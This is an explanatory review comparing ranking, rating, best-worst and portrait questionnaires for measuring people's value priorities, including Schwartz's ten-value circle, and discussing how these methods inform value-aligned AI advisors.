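# Ranking, Rating and Portrait Questionnaires: Eliciting People's Value Priorities Before Building Value-Aligned AI

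## What value questionnaires measure and how they differ

A value questionnaire is a standard set of questions that psychologists use to work out what a person considers important in life, such as security, independence or the welfare of others. Psychologists have used these questionnaires since the 1960s to study voting, religious observance, career choice and differences between cultures. More recently, artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have started using them, because building an assistant that respects its users' values requires some account of those values.

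A list of the values a person holds is of little help in aligning an AI with that person, because most people care about most common values to some degree. The hard cases arise when two values conflict. For example, a parent offered a promotion that would take time away from the children probably wants both success and closeness to the family, and a developer has to find out which the parent would put first.

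Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, built AI advisors around dilemmas of this kind. Their 121 participants first answered a 21-item value questionnaire. For each of eight dilemmas, the researchers compared a participant's scores on the two conflicting values and treated the option associated with the higher-scoring value as the one that fitted the participant. One dilemma set a close friend's birthday party against preparing for a work presentation. If a participant scored higher on benevolence (care for the people close to oneself) than on achievement, the advisor designed to match that person's decision recommended the party. If the questionnaire had put the two values in the wrong order, the advisor would have recommended staying home to work. The researchers needed this ordering to build the advisors, but it does not always determine which option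 fits a person, because one value can support different actions. For example, a parent may take the promotion for the sake of the family's income.

Developers who don't ask users about their values are not neutral, because a model can favour some values over others without being steered. *Model vs. User* (Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues, 2026) examined three open-weight language models before steering them. All three leaned towards independence over security and towards concern for everyone's welfare over power, although the lean away from power was small in two of them. The paper treats both sides of each pair as legitimate, so the right lean depends on the user and the situation. Developers' own priorities are a poor guide to the right lean. *AI and My Values* (2026) cites a survey in which AI practitioners gave more emphasis to fairness, while the general public put safety, privacy and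 performance first. It also describes individual values as highly varied, dependent on context and impossible to observe directly, so researchers have to elicit them.

### Values and value priorities

Much of the current work rests on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, which defines values as broad, desirable goals that vary in importance and guide a person across many situations. *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, his chapter for the European Social Survey (a regular cross-national survey of attitudes), lists six features of values that most theorists accept. Values are beliefs tied to emotion, so people who prize independence become upset when it is threatened. They refer to desirable goals. They apply across situations. Honesty, for example, can matter at work, in sport and among friends, whereas an attitude or a norm usually concerns a particular object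 or action. People use values as standards for judging actions, policies and one another. Each person's values are ordered by importance. Finally, the relative importance of all the values relevant to a decision guides what a person does.

The relative importance of values matters most for anyone who wants to use the answers. Schwartz gives the example of going to church, which may express tradition, conformity, security and benevolence at the expense of pleasure, independence and excitement. We can predict little about whether someone will go from a high score for tradition without scores for the competing values. A person's value priorities are the order or relative weight they give to competing values. A value profile is the set of scores, one for each value, that an instrument yields for one person.

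People may not have this ordering ready to report. Schwartz (2022) notes that people are seldom aware of their values in everyday decisions, and become conscious of them mainly when an action would serve one cherished value and harm another. Many respondents may therefore have to make comparisons they have rarely put into words, which is one reason the form of the question could affect their answers.

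Question wording can also make answers reflect things other than values. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart devised a four-item index that divides people into materialists, who put economic and physical security first, and postmaterialists, who put freedom and self-expression first. Schwartz reports that when other researchers replaced one item, "fighting rising prices", with "creating more jobs", the number of people classed as materialists changed substantially. The jobs item produced more materialists when unemployment was high, and the prices item produced more when inflation was high. Respondents were reacting to the economy as well as expressing lasting priorities, and Schwartz concludes that items meant to measure basic values should not refer to specific circumstances.

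Values also differ from personality traits, even when the same word names both. *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits* (Lake, Bardi and colleagues, 2024) uses kindness as an example. A person with the trait tends to behave kindly, while a person with the value considers being kind an important aim. People often have both, but they can have one without the other. A log of a user's usual behavior is therefore evidence about habits and traits at least as much as about the goals the user would want an assistant to serve.

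### Ten values in a circle

Schwartz derived ten basic values from three requirements of human life: the biological needs of individuals, the need to coordinate with other people, and the survival and welfare of groups. The table lists them in the order the theory places them around a circle, so universalism, in the last row, is next to self-direction, in the first.

| Value | Goal | Wider group |
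|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Openness to change |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | Openness to change |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Openness to change and self-enhancement |
| Achievement | Personal success by society's standards | Self-enhancement |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Self-enhancement |
| Security | Safety and stability for oneself, one's relationships and society | Conservation |
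| Conformity | Restraint of impulses that might upset others or break social rules | Conservation |
| Tradition | Respect for the customs and ideas of one's culture or religion | Conservation |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people with whom one is in close contact | Self-transcendence |
| Universalism | Tolerance and protection for all people and for nature | Self-transcendence |

Two values close together on the circle have similar motives, and a single action can often serve both. Someone can usually seek personal success and authority at the same time, and each tends to help the other. Values on opposite sides tend to conflict, since pursuing one's own success often takes time and effort away from helping people who need it. The wider groups in the table form two axes. Openness to change is opposite conservation, and self-enhancement, the pursuit of one's own interests, is opposite self-transcendence,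 concern for the interests of others. Schwartz adds that people can and do pursue opposing values, but at different times and in different settings rather than in a single act.

Schwartz reports analyses of 210 samples from 67 countries, with 64,271 respondents, that support both the ten values and their arrangement. To check whether the list left anything out, local researchers in 18 countries added values that they thought were important in their own culture but missing from the survey. Schwartz's team had assigned these additions to existing values, and they correlated with those values as expected. Schwartz accepts that no test could prove the list complete.

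The circle gives an AI developer some idea of which measurement errors would do harm. If a questionnaire reversed a user's achievement and power scores, an assistant's advice would often stay the same because one action tends to serve both values, but reversing achievement and benevolence could lead the assistant to give the opposite advice. Park and colleagues and Liscio and colleagues both took their conflicts from opposite sides of the circle, where each value clearly supports a different option. However, Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012) caution in *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* that the spacing around the circle may be uneven, so two directly opposite values are not always the pair in sharpest conflict.

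Schwartz summarises studies in more than 60 countries that found a high level of agreement between societies about which of the ten values matter more on average. Individuals' priorities still differ substantially, so a developer building an assistant that advises individuals has reason to use a questionnaire rather than rely on the average ordering.

The 2012 paper also divided the same circle into 19 narrower values. It split self-direction into independence of thought and independence of action, for example, and security into personal and societal security. In a study in Italy, Spain and Germany, people who gave more weight to societal security were more likely to see immigration as harmful, but the weight they gave to personal security made no difference. A single security score would have hidden this. Schwartz and Cieciuch, in *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49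 Cultural Groups*, later tested a revised questionnaire on 53,472 people and measured 15 of the 19 values reliably in the vast majority of groups. Researchers can merge neighbouring values into the original ten or the four wider groups.

### Naming values and asking for ranks, ratings or choices

Much of the research on value priorities uses four methods. In the Rokeach Value Survey (RVS), respondents rank each of two lists of 18 values by importance. In the Schwartz Value Survey (SVS), they rate the importance of 56 or 57 values. In best-worst scaling, they pick the most and least important values from each of several small sets. In Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ), they read short descriptions of people and say how much each person is like them.

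Researchers often classify these methods as direct or indirect, but those labels can blur two separate distinctions: whether respondents know they are answering questions about values, and what form their answers take. An answer can be a rank, which gives every value its own place; a rating, which scores each value separately and allows ties; or a choice from a small set.

| Instrument | Are values named openly? | Form of the answer |
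|---|---|---|
| RVS | Yes: direct | Rank |
| SVS | Yes: direct | Rating of importance |
| Best-worst scaling | Yes, in its usual form: direct | Choice of most and least important |
| PVQ | No: indirect | Rating of similarity to a described person |

The PVQ, in the last row, is a rating task, though its indirect format makes this easy to miss. Respondents judge each portrait separately on a six-point scale from "very much like me" to "not like me at all", and they can give every portrait the same answer. An argument against ratings in general therefore applies to the PVQ as much as to the SVS.

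The classification also helps in interpreting studies that compare instruments. The SVS and a best-worst survey of Schwartz's values both name the values, so a difference between their results probably comes mainly from the answer format. The SVS and the PVQ both use ratings, so a difference there probably comes mainly from whether the values are named, although the wording and scales also differ. The RVS and the PVQ differ in both features and in the values they cover, since Rokeach's 36 values leave out tradition and power by Schwartz's account, so comparing them cannot show which of these changes caused a difference in results.

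Researchers use the labels "direct" and "indirect" differently. Lake and colleagues write that they elicited priorities "directly" with best-worst scaling because respondents had to compare values with one another. *Using Personal Values to Understand the Motivational Basis of Amity Goal Orientation* uses "most directly" for ratings that researchers have compared with the person's own average. *The Relationship between Self-Report and Indirect Measures of Values* calls the PVQ a direct measure because it contrasts the PVQ with an implicit association test, a timed sorting task in which people do not report on themselves. From here on, "direct" means that an instrument names values and openly asks how important they are, and "indirect" means that researchers infer the values from another kind of answer, such as similarity to a described person. Neither label depends on whether respondents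 rank, rate or choose.

### Reliability, validity and burden

Reliability is the degree to which a measure gives consistent results, and researchers check it in two main ways. To measure test-retest reliability, they ask the same people the same questions twice and correlate the two sets of scores. A correlation of 1 would mean that everyone kept exactly the same relative position. When Israeli students answered the PVQ twice, two weeks apart, their tradition scores correlated at .81. Lake and colleagues found an average correlation of .55 across 20 values over two years, but over an interval that long, the correlation may fall short of 1 partly because the respondents' values changed.

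The other check compares several items meant to measure the same value, usually with Cronbach's alpha, which rises with the number of items and with how strongly they correlate. For *k* items with an average correlation of *r*, standardised alpha equals *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). Two items that correlate at .3 give an alpha of .46, and five such items give .68, so a shorter questionnaire has a lower alpha when its items correlate equally strongly.

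A low alpha can come from varied items rather than careless answers. Among Israeli students, the PVQ items for tradition had an alpha of only .37, although tradition scores were quite stable over two weeks. Schwartz had deliberately chosen varied items to cover the full breadth of each value, and the tradition items combined respect for custom with humility. Schwartz and colleagues later made humility a separate value in the set of 19.

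Validity is the degree to which a questionnaire measures what it is supposed to measure. Nobody can inspect a person's values directly, so researchers often test whether the scores relate to other things as theory predicts. Schwartz, for instance, expected people who believe strongly in discipline and obedience to score high on conformity and low on self-direction. In a German sample of 395, that belief correlated at .54 with conformity and at −.40 with self-direction. Reliable scores can still be inaccurate, because respondents who exaggerate their concern for others to look good may do so again two weeks later.

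Validity matters especially in AI research because researchers often use a questionnaire as the standard for judging everything else. *Value Portrait* (2025), which presents a test of the values that language models express, acknowledges that self-report is imperfect but treats people's PVQ scores as the ground truth about their values, so any error in the PVQ carries over into the test.

Respondent burden is the time and mental effort people need to complete a questionnaire. Schwartz estimated that the 21-item PVQ would take five to six minutes. Even a short list can take a lot of effort if its terms are abstract. Schwartz judged the RVS too abstract for less educated respondents, and he simplified the language of the PVQ until 11-year-olds in Uganda, Canada and Israel understood every item.

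## The case for making people choose: ranking and best-worst scaling

Milton Rokeach, the psychologist who devised the RVS, made comparison part of the definition of a value. In his definition, quoted in Homant's *The Meaning and Ranking of Values* (1967), someone who has a value believes that a way of behaving or a state of life is "preferable to alternative modes of conduct or end states of existence". By that standard, when a person tells us that honesty is important, we also need to know what they would give up for it.

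In *Measuring Value Choices*, Jacoby (2011) agrees with Schwartz that the order of people's values guides their decisions, and points out that respondents rate only one value at a time on a rating scale. If someone rates security 6 and independence 5, the researcher has to assume that they would choose security when the two conflict. In a ranking task, respondents compare the two values themselves.

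The assumption is risky because nearly everyone approves of nearly every value on the list. Respondents who can score every value highly often do, which leaves many of their scores tied or one point apart. If one of Park and colleagues' participants had scored benevolence and achievement equally, the researchers could not have used those scores to match that person with the birthday party rather than the work presentation. *The Measurement of Values for Children*, a comparison of rankings and ratings among American parents, cites a related warning from the psychologist Norman Feather: an easier task may make respondents less willing to make hard decisions about which values matter more. On this view, a ranking task should be difficult because it asks people to make choices that really are difficult, such as whether to put freedom above equality.

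Jacoby wrote that he knew of nobody who had claimed ratings were better in theory. He said researchers chose ratings because rankings take longer, cost more and are awkward to collect by telephone. Online surveys have made ranking much easier to administer.

### Ranking whole lists

The RVS has two lists of 18 values each. The first contains terminal values, which are states of life that people may want to reach, such as freedom, family security, a comfortable life and a world at peace. The second contains instrumental values, which are ways of behaving, such as honesty, ambition, obedience and forgiveness.

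A full ranking of eighteen values shows which value the respondent put higher in each of 153 pairs (18 × 17 / 2). Jacoby notes that Rokeach's respondents gave similar orders when they repeated the task, and that the ranks varied with their social background and politics. But RVS respondents never compare a value on one list with a value on the other. A developer could learn that a user puts honesty above ambition, but not whether the user would give up some comfort to stay honest.

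The sociologist Melvin Kohn used a shorter procedure to study what parents want for their children. Parents saw a card with 13 qualities, among them good manners, honesty, obedience, self-control and an interest in how and why things happen. They picked the three most desirable for a child of their own child's age and sex, and then the most desirable of those three. The interviewer acknowledged that all the qualities might be desirable, but asked for the three least important and then the least important of those. Each quality was then scored from 5 to 1. The most desirable scores 5, the other two favourites score 4, the seven not picked score 3, the other two of the least important three score 2 and the least important scores 1.

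With eight picks, a parent settles the order of 55 of the 78 possible pairs. The other 23 are ties, nearly all among the seven middle qualities. Kohn found that working-class parents gave more weight to obedience, manners and cleanliness, while middle-class parents gave more to self-control, responsibility and curiosity. The ties probably had little effect on this broad contrast, but they would be a bigger problem for an assistant that had to choose between two of the middle qualities.

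### Scores with a fixed total

Rankings produce ipsative scores, meaning that every respondent's scores add up to the same total. Suppose people rank security, independence and benevolence, and a researcher gives 3 points to each person's first choice, 2 to the second and 1 to the third, for a total of 6. If security gets 3 points and benevolence gets 1, independence must get 2, so the last score adds no information. Kohn's grades are also ipsative, since each parent's 13 scores add up to 39.

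A fixed total also makes the scores depend on one another. Even if people's concerns for the three values are unrelated, so that all six orders are equally common, the scores for any two values will correlate at −.5, because a person who moves one value up has to move another down. For *k* values whose scores have equal variance, the average correlation is −1/(*k* − 1). This is −.08 for 13 qualities and −.06 for 18 values, so the effect shrinks as the list gets longer.

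These built-in correlations cause trouble for factor analysis, which uses a few underlying tendencies to explain the correlations among many scores. For example, a general preference for conformity might explain why the same parents favour obedience, manners and neatness. Ordinary factor analysis assumes that the errors left over in different scores are unrelated. Rankings violate this assumption because a parent who mistakenly ranks obedience too high must rank some other quality too low.

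These scores are also hard to use in factor analysis, because many standard methods need the inverse of the covariance matrix. In the three-value example, each score has a variance of 2/3 and a covariance of −1/3 with each of the other two. Every row therefore adds up to zero (2/3 − 1/3 − 1/3), so the matrix is singular (it has no inverse). Researchers can get an invertible matrix by dropping one value, but the errors in the remaining scores are still related.

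According to *The Measurement of Values for Children*, researchers including Kohn and Rokeach often ignored these problems. The sociologists Alwin and Jackson built a modified model that accounts for the fixed total. Applied to a 1980 survey, it recovered Kohn's contrast between self-direction and conformity, but the fit was mediocre, at .66 on an index where 1 is perfect. Jacoby thinks that newer statistical methods for ranked data have removed the obstacle. This obstacle matters mainly to researchers who test whether an instrument measures what it should. A developer who only wants to know how one user orders their values doesn't need factor analysis.

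### Choosing the most and least important

Asking people to compare every pair of values would be the most thorough form of forced comparison, but it becomes impractical as lists grow. Louviere, Lings and colleagues (2013) point out in *An Introduction to the Application of (Case 1) Best-Worst Scaling* that six items need 15 questions and 72 items need 2,556. Jordan Louviere, a marketing researcher, invented best-worst scaling as an alternative in 1988, according to *Using Best-Worst Scaling to measure all sorts of things* (2021), seminar slides from the Australian and New Zealand Academy of Management.

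Best-worst scaling assumes that people can pick the most and least important items in a small set more reliably than they can order the rest. The two picks also show the order of several pairs at once. If someone sees four values and chooses A as most important and D as least, we know the order of every pair except B and C. With five values, we know the order of seven of the ten pairs.

Researchers usually design the sets so that every item appears equally often and every pair of items appears together equally often. Statisticians call this a balanced incomplete block design, "incomplete" because no set contains all the items. Louviere and colleagues justify the balance on statistical grounds, but also because respondents who see one item more often than the rest may conclude that the survey is really about that item and change their answers.

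An item's score is the number of times a respondent chose it as most important, minus the number of times they chose it as least important, divided by the number of times it appeared. Scores run from −1, for an item always chosen as least important, to 1, for an item always chosen as most important.

Louviere and colleagues illustrate the method with six weekend destinations arranged in ten sets of three. Each destination appears five times, and appears with each of the others twice. The same design works for six values. The table shows the answers of an imaginary respondent who always answers according to a fixed ranking of the values.

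| Value | Times most important | Times least important | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 5 | 0 | (5 − 0) / 5 = 1.0 |
| Self-direction | 3 | 0 | (3 − 0) / 5 = 0.6 |
| Security | 2 | 1 | (2 − 1) / 5 = 0.2 |
| Achievement | 0 | 1 | (0 − 1) / 5 = −0.2 |
| Tradition | 0 | 3 | (0 − 3) / 5 = −0.6 |
| Power | 0 | 5 | (0 − 5) / 5 = −1.0 |

In a balanced design the scores always add up to zero, because each set adds one "most" and one "least". Best-worst scores are therefore ipsative too, which is easy to overlook because they look like ordinary measurements. The ANZAM slides describe a study in which managers judged ten business strategies. When managers rated the strategies, all 45 correlations between them were positive, which the slides attribute to a habit of calling everything important. The best-worst scores had correlations from −.31 to .14, and a factor analysis found four factors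 that explained 17, 16, 13 and 13 per cent of the variation. The slides present these factors as structure that the ratings had hidden. But ten unrelated items scored this way would correlate at −.11 on average, and the same analysis would find nine factors explaining 11 per cent each. The ratings probably did have the bias that the slides describe, but four factors of that size are weak evidence of a hidden structure.

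Best-worst scaling can also handle lists that are too long for one person to judge in full. Louviere and colleagues measured the reputation of more than 70 marketing journals by dividing sets of three journals among 529 academics, each of whom judged only 12 sets. The combined answers gave a ranking for the whole group but no full ranking for any individual. A developer could use this design to learn the public's priorities among dozens of principles, but it would be little help in advising a single user.

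### The experiment against the Schwartz Value Survey

Lee, Soutar and Louviere (2005), in *An Alternative Approach to Measuring Schwartz's Values*, compared best-worst scaling with the SVS in a randomised experiment. They recruited adults from an online consumer panel in Western Australia for a survey about travel plans. The survey versions differed only in the values section, where 202 people completed the SVS and 404 completed a best-worst task with 11 sets. Each option in the task combined three SVS items that had measured a value reliably across cultures, such as "Successful, capable, ambitious" for achievement.

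The paper describes sets of six, in which each respondent saw each of the ten values six times and each pair three times, and mentions a complementary design in which each value appeared five times. But the counts for the sets of six balance for eleven items, not ten. Eleven sets of six contain 66 places, and ten values seen six times each would fill only 60. The researchers had probably split universalism into concern for society and concern for nature. The paper's sample question includes an option made up only of items about nature, and ANZAM splits universalism this way in its results for eleven values from the 2008 version of the survey.

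Benevolence ranked highest with both methods, and stimulation, tradition and power ranked lowest. On the SVS, where scores run from −1 to 7, the averages for the ten values ranged from 1.89 to 4.51. Eight were above the midpoint, and universalism, security, self-direction and conformity all averaged 4.36. The best-worst averages ranged from −0.55 to 0.40, which is almost half of the available scale, compared with a third for the SVS. Some values that tied on the SVS had different best-worst averages, such as self-direction (0.18) and security (0.06).

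Much of this wider spread, which Lee and colleagues count as an advantage, comes from the scales themselves. For a fairer comparison, we can divide the gap between the highest and lowest averages by the typical standard deviation, which measures how much respondents differed from one another. This gives 2.0 for the SVS and 2.3 for best-worst scaling, so the two methods separated the values almost equally well.

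The difference was larger when the researchers tested Schwartz's circle. They drew a map for each method, placing values close together if the same people tended to favour them, and compared the order of the values around the map with the theory's. The rank correlation was 0.99 for best-worst scaling and 0.73 for the SVS. On the SVS map, achievement and security were on the wrong side of the circle, near benevolence. This is the experiment's strongest result for best-worst scaling, because a fixed total pushes some values apart but does not determine which values end up next to each other. However, the best-worst map drew on twice as many people, and SVS data from many other samples have supported the circle, so 0.73 may be an unusually poor result for the SVS.

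The third test used 20 everyday behaviours, two for each value, which respondents rated from "never" to "all the time". A good measure of achievement, for example, should correlate with achievement behaviours and not with unrelated ones. With unadjusted SVS scores, 111 of the 200 possible correlations were statistically significant, and 55 of those linked a value to a behaviour that belonged neither to that value nor to a neighbour on the circle. Best-worst scores produced only eight such links. The SVS produced only seven after the researchers adjusted its results for each person's average answers, which has much the same purpose as centring. Chance alone would produce about seven among the roughly 140 unrelated pairs. Best-worst scaling therefore did much better than raw ratings on this test and about as well as adjusted ones.

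The SVS questionnaire took 12 minutes longer on average than the best-worst version. The researchers timed whole questionnaires, not the values sections alone, but they assigned people at random to versions that were otherwise the same, so the values section is the likely cause. Some of the saving came from covering fewer items, since the SVS group rated 57 and the best-worst group saw only about 30 of them, bundled in threes. The published article, *The best-worst scaling approach* (2008), also found a significant time saving and recovered the circle in a series of samples.

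Later comparisons found a smaller advantage. Lee, Soutar and colleagues, in *Schwartz Values Clusters and Tourists' Activities*, used each method to sort Western Australians into four groups by their values, then tested whether the groups differed on 35 holiday activities. The SVS groups differed significantly on 12 activities and the best-worst groups on 11.

Best-worst questions may be especially useful in research across cultures. Some people and cultures favour the top, middle or ends of a rating scale, but there is only one way to pick the most important item in a set. Translators also need only two labels, "most" and "least", instead of a graded series. *Exploring shifts in values among urban Senegalese* used the method partly because people apply different standards when they rate themselves.

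In *An Examination of the Relationship between Values and Holiday Benefits across Cultures*, Lee, Soutar and colleagues tested this advantage in the United States, the United Kingdom, South Korea and China. They expected, for example, that people who valued openness to change would want unfamiliar experiences on holiday and that people who valued conservation would want safety. In the two Asian countries, 10 of the 12 expected correlations were significant when the researchers used best-worst questions for both the values and the holiday benefits. Only three were significant when they used best-worst questions for one set and ratings for the other, whichever set was rated. The best-worst value scores thus did no better than SVS scores unless the benefit questions were also best-worst, and the shared format may have strengthened the correlations.

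### The revised scale for 20 values

Support for the theory of 19 narrower values had come from a single instrument, the revised PVQ, so it might partly have reflected the portrait format. In *Testing and Extending Schwartz Refined Value Theory Using a Best–Worst Scaling Approach* (2019), Lee, Sneddon and colleagues, including Schwartz himself, tested the theory with a new best-worst scale. They added a twentieth value, animal welfare, and ran three studies with 784, 439 and 383 participants. All three supported the theory and the new value. In the third, they also compared the scale with the revised PVQ and with behaviours that express each value. They found that scores for the same value agreed across methods, that different values remained distinct, and that the best-worst answers were reliable on retesting.

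Lake and colleagues report that respondents to this scale see 21 sets of five items. Each item appears in five sets, and each pair of items appears together exactly once. Each item is therefore compared with 20 others, four in each set, which makes 21 items in all, one more than the 20 values for which Lake and colleagues report scores. From 42 picks, two per set, researchers learn the order of 147 of the 210 possible pairs directly, and they estimate the rest from the scores.

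Before scoring the answers, Lake and colleagues checked whether people chose consistently. Of their 2,875 respondents, 92 per cent picked at least one value as most important on four or five of its five appearances. The check provides little evidence about the values in the middle, which people may rarely pick as either most or least important.

Lake and colleagues also used a score based on the square root of the ratio of "most" to "least" choices. It runs from 0.25 to 4 and has 20 possible levels, more than the simple difference gives. For example, picking a value as most important twice and least important once gives the same difference as picking it as most important once and never as least important, but the ratio-based scores differ. The finer scale suited the researchers' statistical method, which needs nearly continuous scores, but it cannot add information that was missing from the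 respondent's choices.

### Whether people have an order to report

Forced choice can show differences that do not exist. A person who cares equally about freedom and equality has to put one of them first. If they pick freedom, their answer looks the same as that of someone who would sacrifice equality without hesitation. Jacoby considers this likely for ambivalent people, who feel torn between principles, and for indifferent people, who see no important difference between them. Both groups will usually produce a ranking if asked.

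Jacoby devised a test for this problem. In his model, each value *i* has a fixed importance *I*ᵢ for a given person, but each answer also includes a random error *e*ᵢ that averages zero. The person picks value *i* over value *j* when *I*ᵢ + *e*ᵢ is greater than *I*ⱼ + *e*ⱼ. If the two values are equally important, the choice depends only on the errors, and the person should switch between them when asked repeatedly. People who really do rank their values should mostly repeat their choices.

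He used a 2006 survey in which 812 American adults judged freedom, equality, economic security, social order and morality. They saw all ten possible sets of three and picked the most and least important value in each, so every pair came up three times. Someone answering at random would, on average, order 2.5 of the ten pairs the same way all three times. In the survey, the most common number of consistent pairs was six, 83.5 per cent of people were consistent on at least five, and nobody was consistent on all ten.

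Jacoby also checked whether each person's choices formed a single order. Someone who usually picks freedom over equality, and equality over social order, should also pick freedom over social order. About 70 per cent of respondents in the 2006 survey passed this test for all five values, compared with 88 per cent in a similar survey from 2005. For the remaining 30 per cent in 2006, no complete ranking of the five values matched their usual choices.

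After the election that autumn, 652 people ranked the same five values in a simple ranking task. The median correlation between a person's ranking and their earlier choices was .70. For 12 per cent the correlation was negative, meaning their ranking tended to reverse their earlier choices. Jacoby thinks random error is a likelier cause than real changes of mind. The simple ranking still compared well with the longer task, and it better predicted which party people identified with. Most people seem to have a rough order of values that forced choice can reveal. For a substantial minority, though, a complete ranking would give a developer more detail than the person's own choices support.

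Best-worst scaling can reveal some ties that a ranking hides. If the respondent in the table above were torn between benevolence and self-direction, and picked each once in the two sets that included both, both values would score 0.8. The revised scale reveals ties less well because each pair of values appears together only once. If a user is torn between two values, the developer sees a single choice between them and has to use the other answers to judge how close they are.

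### How strongly people hold their values

A more serious limitation is that a ranking does not show how important each value is to a person. Suppose three people rated the importance of security, independence and benevolence out of ten. The first would give them 9, 8 and 7, the second 9, 2 and 1, and the third 3, 2 and 1. All three would produce the same ranking, so an assistant that knew only the ranking would treat them alike. Yet the first might accept slightly less security for much more independence, the second probably would not, and the third does not care much about any of these values.

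The best-worst scores in the table don't fill this gap, even though they have decimals. They are evenly spaced only because the imaginary respondent was perfectly consistent, and all three people above would get identical scores if they were equally consistent. Louviere and colleagues explain that the method relies on how often people choose one item over another to estimate the distance between the two. People often change their choice when two items are close together, but rarely when they are far apart. The method therefore needs some inconsistency, and it works best with many choices or many people. In their example with 420 Sydney residents, the average scores for the six destinations closely matched the average number of trips people said they had taken. But the researchers advise caution in drawing conclusions about one person from their scores, especially for items in the middle,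 and an assistant that adapts to one user needs those individual scores.

Supporters of forced choice can answer that the overall level of someone's ratings is a poor guide to how strongly they hold their values. A person who rates everything at 6 or 7 may care deeply about all of it or may just prefer high numbers, and either way, the level doesn't show which value they would put first. Lee, Soutar and Louviere overstate the case when they say that best-worst scaling matches adjusted SVS scores "without any loss of information", because best-worst respondents never report how important their values are overall.

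Rankings are harder to defend at the bottom of the list, because the value a person ranks last may be one they still cherish, one they have no interest in, or one they reject. SVS respondents can rate a value −1 to mark it as opposed to their principles, but in a ranking or best-worst task they can only put it last. An assistant might then still give some weight to a goal the user wants it to avoid.

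## The case for rating each value

Jacoby knew of nobody who had claimed that ratings were better in theory, but Schwartz (1994) had already done so in *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?*, arguing that rating is probably closer than ranking to the way people use their values. A ranking requires a definite preference between every pair of values, but people rarely weigh their values so precisely in everyday decisions, and they may notice one value and overlook another. When people rate a value, they can judge its importance separately while keeping the others roughly in mind. This argument is weaker for dilemmas like those in Park and colleagues' study, where people already know that two of their values conflict.

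Schwartz also gave practical reasons for rating values. Respondents can give the same rating to two values they care about equally. They also don't have to compare values directly, which may be hard with values such as health, a personal goal, and social order, a goal for society. Respondents can also mark a value as one they reject, which is useful in research across cultures because people in one society may reject a goal that people in another admire.

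Ratings also suit long lists. To rank 57 values, a respondent would have to settle the order of 1,596 pairs, but rating them takes only 57 answers. Researchers can also add values that matter locally and still compare ratings of the original ones across countries, whereas in a ranking, a new value that someone puts first moves every other value down a place.

Raw ratings have no fixed total, so researchers can analyze them with standard statistical methods. Ratings also show both the order of priorities and how important each value is. Soutar (2021) promotes best-worst scaling in the ANZAM slides but accepts several advantages of ratings, including that they are easy to use, can cover many items and allow negative values.

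### How the Schwartz Value Survey works

The SVS has two lists. The first contains 30 values phrased as nouns, such as "wisdom" and "an exciting life". The second contains 26 or 27, depending on the version, phrased as adjectives, such as "honest" and "daring". A short explanation follows each value. For equality it is "equal opportunity for all", and for pleasure it is "gratification of desires". Respondents rate each value as a guiding principle in their own lives, using this scale:

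| Rating | Label |
|---|---|
| 7 | Of supreme importance |
| 6 | Very important |
| 4 and 5 | No label |
| 3 | Important |
| 1 and 2 | No label |
| 0 | Not important |
| −1 | Opposed to my values |

McGraw Hill's *Self-Assessment*, a student exercise based on the SVS, gives the instructions in full:

1. Read the whole of the first list.
2. Choose the most important value and rate it.
3. Choose the value most opposed to your own and rate it −1. If there isn't one, choose the least important value and rate it 0 or 1.
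4. Rate the remaining values, using all the numbers and distinguishing between the values as much as possible. Ordinarily, no more than two values should get a 7.
5. Do the same for the second list.

The second and third steps are meant to anchor the scale by having respondents fix its two ends before they rate anything else. For this reason, Schwartz's later guide to the questionnaires, *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (2021), describes the SVS as a combination of rating and ranking.

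Researchers then average the ratings of the items that represent each of the ten values. Benevolence, for example, has five items: helpful, honest, forgiving, loyal and responsible. Someone who rates them 7, 6, 6, 5 and 6 scores 6.0. An average of five ratings moves in steps of 0.2, so two values are less likely to tie than two single items. Only 46 of the 57 items count towards the ten scores, because Schwartz left out items whose meaning varied between cultures, such as self-respect.

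Both lists use the same scale, so researchers can compare a value on one with a value on the other, which they can't do with the RVS. This works only if respondents use the scale in the same way for both lists. Schwartz thinks the anchoring steps ensure this, because values on the same list did not group together in his analyses, although they had in some earlier research. The grammatical form of the values seems to make little difference. Schwartz cites a study by Weishut in which 166 Israeli teachers rated 16 values in both forms and gave almost the same answers.

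### Why the scale is lopsided

Seven of the nine points on the scale express some degree of importance, and only one expresses opposition. Schwartz chose this shape after trying different scales. He explains in *Basic Human Values* that people see most values as mildly to very important, so the scale offers more distinctions in that range. A symmetrical scale would have given respondents several ways to reject a value and fewer ways to distinguish between the values they cared about.

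The scale's disadvantage is its uneven steps. Bouman, Steg and Kiers (2018), in *Measuring Values in Environmental Research*, warn that respondents may treat the scale as symmetrical, and that the unequal distances complicate the statistics. The step from 0 to −1 is a change from indifference to rejection, while the step from 4 to 5 is a small change in importance, but an average counts both as one point. If someone rated one item 7 and another −1, the average would be 3, or "important", which describes neither answer. This weakens the claim that ratings suit standard statistics, although the problem matters less when few people use the bottom of the scale.

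Borg and Bardi (2016), in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, analysed SVS answers from 327 British psychology students and found that none had rated any value −1. The option to reject a value added nothing for these students, but it may be more useful in other populations.

### Why scores bunch near the top

The main weakness of ratings is that people rate nearly every value as important. In *Using Personal Values to Understand the Motivational Basis of Amity Goal Orientation*, 146 Israeli business students completed a 44-item version of the SVS, which the researchers scored as 12 values by splitting universalism into three. The average scores ranged only from 2.98 to 5.15, and nine of the 12 were at least 4. Benevolence averaged 4.94 and achievement 4.89, although they are on opposite sides of Schwartz's circle. Individual students may have had clearer priorities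 than the averages suggest, but many probably had scores too close together to show which value they would put first.

Bouman and colleagues note that respondents find it hard to put one value above another when asked directly, and that this may frustrate them and lead them to give similar answers throughout. To counter this, researchers usually ask people to vary their answers, as the SVS instructions do.

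People who give similar ratings to different values may be answering honestly. *Scaled Paired Comparisons as an Alternative to Ratings and Rankings* (2025) uses the term "valid straightlining" for cases in which a respondent gives every item the same rating and means it. A developer can't tell from the answers alone whether a respondent meant the identical ratings or gave them out of boredom.

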